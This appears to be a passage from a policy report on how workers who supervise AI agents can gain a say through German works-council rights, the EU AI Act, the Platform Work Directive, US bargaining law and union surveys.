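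*Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (Doellgast, Kämpf and Langes, 2026) compares how works councils tried to influence AI tools at three German information and communications technology companies. It examines the conditions under which workers can gain a say, but it also leaves open whether the tools make fewer mistakes once they have one. Greco (2023) describes an earlier comparison of telecom call centres in Germany and Norway, which found that worker representatives in both countries had protected employees' privacy, though by different routes. Doellgast, who worked on both studies, called legal rights "crucial". The experience of the Kaiser nurses, who had a contract clause and a petition but no veto, is at least consistent with that.

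A legal right is less useful if the employer can move the work. In a 2025 working paper for the International Labour Organization, Doellgast and her co-authors conclude that negotiations over AI are more effective where employers can't easily escape them, where institutions support collective voice, and where unions include all the workers concerned. A refund team could negotiate a good agreement, and the shop could then give the team's work to a contractor with no union. The agreement would need to bind contractors too, or less experienced people would end up supervising the agent.

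The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, which introduces a new project on German works councils, describes the subject as "largely unstudied". Telekom could supply some of the missing evidence by publishing how often works councils demanded an extra check of an AI system, what the checks found and how long the repairs took. Outsiders could then see whether the councils were catching faults that the company's own tests had missed.

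## Legal rights over AI at work and how far they are used

Deutsche Telekom's works council negotiated from a strong position, because a German employer can't introduce technology that monitors employees until the council agrees. Most agent supervisors have weaker rights. In early December 2026, a refund worker might be able to block the log that records her ticket times, demand talks about it or only complain, depending on where she works and who employs her.

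### Consent in Germany

The German right of consent comes from the Works Constitution Act. The Act mentions only technology "designed" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance, but courts apply it to any software that can do this, whatever the employer intends. If the employer and works council can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides.

However, the right depends on what the software records about employees, not on how much damage an agent could do. In January 2024, Hamburg's labour court refused a works council's request to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts. The employer couldn't see what staff did in those accounts, so the court found no monitoring that required the council's consent. By the same reasoning, a council might have no veto over an agent that could pay out thousands of dollars but kept no record of individual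 workers.

The Works Council Modernisation Act of 2021 added two rights that deal with AI directly. The employer must tell the council in good time about plans to use AI in work processes and discuss the effects on employees. The council can also bring in an outside expert at the company's expense. It normally has to show that it needs one, but not when it has to assess AI. For example, before the shop switches on a refund agent, an expert could check whether it misreads photographs. The council and the employer still have to agree on the expert and the fee.

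The right to an expert gives employers and works councils a new reason to argue about what counts as AI, because an employer who calls a product ordinary software might not have to pay for an expert. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) reports on a survey of German companies for the Weizenbaum Institute, a publicly funded research centre. In 2025, 28 percent of works council members said they had disputes with management over what counts as AI, up from 22 percent a year earlier. The cost of experts may be one cause of these disputes.

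### Competent oversight in the AI Act

Worker representatives in all but small firms in the European Union already have consultation rights, and the EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. A company that uses one must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it, and must support them. The supplier must build the system so that these people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, overrule it and stop it. Before using a high-risk system on workers, an employer must also inform them and their representatives.

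These duties do not apply yet because an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July 2026 and postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

Even then, they probably won't cover the refund agent. The list of high-risk uses includes software that evaluates employees or decides who gets a loan, but not software that decides refunds. So the Act may protect the refund worker when software evaluates her, but not in her role supervising the agent. A bank, however, will have to give an employee who checks an agent's decisions on consumer loans real authority to overrule the agent, which the bankers interviewed by Lee and colleagues mostly lacked.

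The bank will not have to ask her how many loans she can check in an hour. She could complain to the authority that enforces the Act, arguing that an overseer with 30 seconds per case doesn't have the "support" the Act requires. Regulators and courts haven't yet settled how much time competent oversight takes, and their answer may matter more to supervisors than the right to be informed.

Other gaps will remain. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) points out that the Act leaves out management software that doesn't meet its definition of AI. The paper also notes that a system can comply with the EU's data protection law and still set unreasonable targets. The 30-second timer, for example, breaks no privacy rule.

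### App workers and the Quality Jobs Act

The Platform Work Directive comes closest in European law to protecting people who supervise AI agents. It covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that assign work through an app. The people who oversee a platform's automated decisions must have the training and authority to overrule them, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate, with workers' representatives, how its systems affect the people who work through it. Couriers and drivers get information about the systems, human review of important decisions and the right to contest them, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) explains.

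An employee who reinstates a courier after software wrongly suspended him would therefore have explicit protection, but a refund worker who overrules an agent to help a customer would not, because the shop isn't a platform. Extending this rule to everyone who oversees automated decisions would be a fairly small legal change, and it would address the fear of punishment that keeps some supervisors from stepping in.

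Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). The day before, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) had named Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as the countries with laws in place. About half of the other 24 were debating bills. Lithuania appears to be the fourth country that met the deadline, judging by *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reported in November that the chamber representing Germany's states had only recently asked the government to draft a bill. Until a country passes its law, workers there generally can't enforce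 the directive against a private company, although the European Commission can take the government to court.

The Commission plans to give ordinary employees some similar rights in a Quality Jobs Act. As of 5 December 2026, it had not published a proposal. Finunions' *Euroopassa tarvitaan panostuksia työn laatuun* (2026), from the Finnish unions' office in Brussels, gives 15 December as the expected publication date. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, a law firm's briefing from the consultation period, notes that the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several laws.

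The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) includes AI at work as one of five subjects. The Commission aims to make automated decisions more transparent and centred on people, and to protect employees from excessive monitoring. Such rules could help the refund worker challenge how her employer uses her ticket times, but not how much the agent may pay out.

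She would also have to wait for a Quality Jobs Act to reach national law. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, the EU adopted it in October 2024, and member states had until December 2026 to write it into national law. At the same pace, a Quality Jobs Act would reach national law around the end of 2031, and the shop may have replaced its agent several times by then.

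### Bargaining in the United States

American law gives a say mainly to workers with a union, and only about 6 percent of private-sector employees belong to one. Under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, an employer must bargain with the union over wages, hours and other conditions of employment, but doesn't have to reach an agreement. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty to bargain covers the decision to adopt an AI agent.

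Unions can point to the Fibreboard case of 1964, in which the Supreme Court held that a company had to bargain before it replaced its maintenance staff with a contractor's workers doing the same jobs. Replacing refund workers with an agent looks similar. But Justice Potter Stewart wrote in a separate opinion that some decisions, such as investing in labour-saving machinery, belong to management alone. In 1981 the Court ruled that a company need not bargain over closing part of its business for economic reasons, though it must bargain over the effects on employees.

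Bargaining over effects could cover much of what matters to agent supervisors, such as workload, training and what happens to people whose jobs disappear. A union would also have a good case for bargaining over the log of ticket times, because the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, decided in 1997 that employers must bargain over hidden cameras. It would have a harder case for bargaining over the agent's payment limit, which is further from working conditions. Some unions have signed contracts that leave decisions about technology to management, and they can lose the right to bargain over it until the contract expires.

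A company without a union could break the law by setting up its own supervisors' council. The 1935 Act bans employers from dominating or financing an organisation through which employees deal with them about working conditions. Congress wanted to end "company unions", which employers had used to keep independent unions out. In the 1992 Electromation case, the Board ordered a nonunion company to disband joint committees on subjects such as absenteeism and pay.

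"Dealing" usually means that employees make proposals and managers accept or reject them. Brainstorming sessions are allowed, and the Board ruled in 2001 that committees with the power to decide are too. An employer may therefore face less legal risk if it lets a committee of refund workers set the timer than if it asks them to recommend a setting. The joint task force in the Kaiser agreement avoids the problem because independent unions negotiated it.

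The Act protects workers who raise a shared complaint, even if they have no union. Six refund workers who protest together about the timer are therefore safer from dismissal than one who complains only about her own shifts. The Act doesn't give this protection to people who supervise other employees. An AI agent isn't an employee, so supervising one shouldn't cost a worker her protection, but if she also assigns tickets to her colleagues, her employer might argue that she is legally a supervisor.

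### Contractors and supervisors abroad

An employer can avoid most of these duties by outsourcing the work. If a German shop hires an outside call centre to supervise its agent, the shop's works council doesn't represent the people who approve the refunds. Those workers can elect a council at the call centre, but the call centre may have no control over the timer or the payment limit, because the shop set both. If the call centre is in Manila, German law doesn't give them a council. The AI Act can apply to a foreign company when its system's results affect people in the EU, but it doesn't give that company's employees a right to bargain.

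Bronowicka and Kocher describe subcontracting as a structural problem in German food delivery and think banning subcontracted labour there would help. According to the European Federation of Building and Woodworkers (EFBWW), 800 workers from several industries rallied outside the Commission's headquarters on 1 December 2026 for a Quality Jobs Act that would limit subcontracting and make every company in the chain liable. Such liability could make a shop pay when its contractor breaks employment law, though it would do little about a timer that is legal but too short.

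An agreement that also binds the shop's contractors might help more. The shop's employees have their own reason to ask for one, since worse conditions elsewhere make it cheaper to move their jobs. But they would be negotiating for people they may never meet, and might give up that demand first.

### What councils and unions do with their rights

Krzywdzinski and Wotschack's survey tests fairly directly whether legal rights lead to influence, because every company in it had a works council. Interviewers spoke to managers at 385 companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025, and to the works council at a little over half of them. The companies had at least 50 employees and came from manufacturing, energy and services where AI seemed useful. In 2025, 62 percent used AI in regular operations, up from 50 percent in 2024.

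That year, 53 percent of councils said they took part in introducing new technology, 44 percent in monitoring its use and 35 percent in planning it. The planning figure is the most worrying, because a company decides during planning what an agent may do and how many people will check it. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack describe some companies where councils and management cooperate and others where councils have to fight repeatedly for rights they already have. In the second group, the two sides argue about how long a trial should last, whether to bring in experts and how managers may use performance data. Both groups include companies from every industry they studied, although cooperation is somewhat more common in larger companies.

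The councils' influence hardly changed between the two surveys, but their knowledge of AI improved.

| Works councils that said they | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Had enough information from management to understand the AI in use | 25% | 37% |
| Had enough opportunities for training | 42% | 57% |
| Had done nothing to build up expertise on AI | 70% | 51% |
| Had used the 2021 law's rules on outside experts | 16% | 17% |

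Only about one council in six had used the right to an expert, even though most said they didn't have enough information. Some may not have had an AI system important enough to justify arguing over the expert's fees. Councils also said it had become harder to get outside advice on introducing AI, possibly because they now needed specialists in particular systems and could find only general consultants.

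The number of companies with an agreement specifically about AI rose from four to 31. It also rose from two to 12 among companies that took part in both years, so a change in the sample doesn't explain the increase. Still, only about 13 percent of the 233 councils interviewed in 2025 had such an agreement. The survey didn't assess the agreements, which may range from some as strong as Deutsche Telekom's to brief statements of good intentions. Its questions covered technology and AI in general, with none specifically about agents. Companies without a council, which include most small German firms, presumably consult their workers less.

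Sweden has strong unions and a law requiring employers to negotiate before important changes at work, although the employer can decide alone if the talks fail. When Unionen, the country's largest union for private-sector office staff, surveyed its workplace branches, 83 percent reported that their employer had introduced AI. Feldbaum (2026) reports in *AI kommer i små steg* that only 16 percent had discussed or negotiated its introduction or planned to negotiate. That is at most a fifth of the workplaces with AI, and the share that had negotiated must be smaller.

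Unionen's branch at the mining company Boliden shows why this happens even where relations are good. The branch negotiated the introduction of a large personnel system in detail, and it bargained over a system that tracks employees' locations so that managers couldn't use it to complain about toilet breaks. But a branch official, Andreas Mårtensson, told Feldbaum that he finds it hard to know which later updates to negotiate. He wondered whether a system is still the one the union agreed to after five years of updates. New union representatives learn in their first week of training that a reorganisation requires negotiation, but not whether an update that makes Microsoft Teams show people's locations also requires it.

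Agents make this problem worse, because a supplier can replace the model overnight without changing anything on the supervisor's screen. An agreement could prevent some arguments by listing the changes that reopen negotiations, such as a higher payment limit, a smaller share of refunds under review or a new model. Negotiating over every minor update would exhaust both sides. Unionen's larger and more influential branches negotiate most often, which suggests that a six-person refund team would need help from a bigger organisation.

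### What acceptance can show

Krzywdzinski and Wotschack report that employees accept AI more readily in companies that involve them and their works council. This finding is a correlation from the 2024 survey. Having a say may make people more willing to work with AI, but several other explanations would also fit.

Companies that involve their staff may have higher acceptance because they do so when they expect little resistance. They may also differ from other companies in other ways. For example, acceptance is higher where more employees have degrees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 companies employ many graduates and 100 employ few. In the first group, 70 involve their staff, and half of the companies have high acceptance whether or not they involve staff. In the second, 30 involve their staff, and a fifth have high acceptance, again regardless of involvement. High acceptance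 would then appear in 41 percent of the companies that involve their staff and 29 percent of the others, even though involvement had no effect.

The survey's figures on employees' acceptance come from managers and works council members, not from the employees themselves. In 2025, 40 percent of council members thought acceptance was high, compared with only 25 percent of managers. A council chair who helped introduce a system might rate its acceptance generously, because the rating is partly a judgment on her own work.

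The figures were lower a year earlier, at 28 percent of council members and 15 percent of managers. Involvement can't explain much of the increase, since it barely changed over that year. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack think it more likely that people were getting used to AI by using chatbots, including in their private lives. They could learn more about involvement from the 160 companies surveyed in both years by checking whether acceptance rose faster where the works council had gained influence.

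A 2022 OECD survey asked workers in finance and manufacturing in seven countries how AI affected their performance and working conditions. Workers were more positive about these effects when their employer consulted them or their representatives about new technology. This is a correlation, and the same workers reported both the consultation and the effects of AI.

Acceptance is the wrong measure of safety. The forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people can come to accept an algorithm without having better reason to, and neither survey measured whether workers caught more errors.

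### The argument over stronger rights

European unions want binding rules. ETUC (2026), the confederation that represents them in Brussels, argues that companies too often restructure without planning, investing in skills or properly consulting workers' representatives. According to industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, ETUC said in July that the European Commission had chosen the right subjects but that voluntary measures wouldn't work.

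The labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano go further and want collective bargaining over both the introduction and the design of AI systems. They argue that workers who hear about a system shortly before the employer installs it have no real influence. They would also require employers to assess risks in advance, suspend harmful systems and remain responsible for software they buy from others. The last two demands would be the most useful for agent supervisors. A duty to suspend harmful systems would make it harder for an employer to ignore a worker's warning, and an employer responsible for purchased software couldn't blame the supplier.

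They support their case with an EU survey from October 2026, in which 42 percent of small and medium-sized companies already used AI or algorithmic management and 36 percent used it to monitor performance. These figures show that the subject is urgent, but not that bargaining would make the systems work better.

Employers think the existing rules are enough, or already too much. BusinessEurope (2026), the main European employers' federation, says that good jobs result from competitiveness. The German employers' confederation, BDA, complains in its *Position paper on AI and algorithmic management at work* (2026) that companies already have to follow the data protection law, the AI Act, the Platform Work Directive and rules on safety and consultation. It wants these laws to refer to one another so that employers don't have to meet the same requirement twice. BDA's *Position paper on the European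 Commission’s proposed Quality Jobs Act* (2026) opposes any further "bureaucracy" for AI.

The German survey gives some support to the argument about competitiveness. Among companies where AI had raised productivity, 82 percent of managers said they used the time saved to improve products and eliminate errors. The gains reduced the intensity of work in 47 percent of these companies and led to staff cuts in 40 percent. But managers were describing their own decisions, and all of these companies had works councils, so the figures can't show that competitive companies would treat workers the same way without legal rights.

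If around half of German works councils have no regular part in introducing technology, despite having some of the strongest rights in Europe, unions may gain little from new rights without enforcement. A fine for installing a system before consulting the works council might be more effective than another duty to consult. The Commission's plans include stronger inspections and penalties, which may matter more to workers who supervise AI agents than the plans' chapter on AI.

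The employers' complaint about duplication is reasonable for personal data and monitoring, which several laws cover at once. It is much weaker for the quality of supervision. Suppose the refund worker's representatives object that 30 seconds is too short to catch the agent's mistakes. Data protection law doesn't cover this, and the AI Act's oversight duties probably won't apply to a refund agent. Workplace safety law might help if the pace is making her ill, but not if it is only costing customers money. That leaves the consultation directive, which allows the shop to hear the objection without changing anything.
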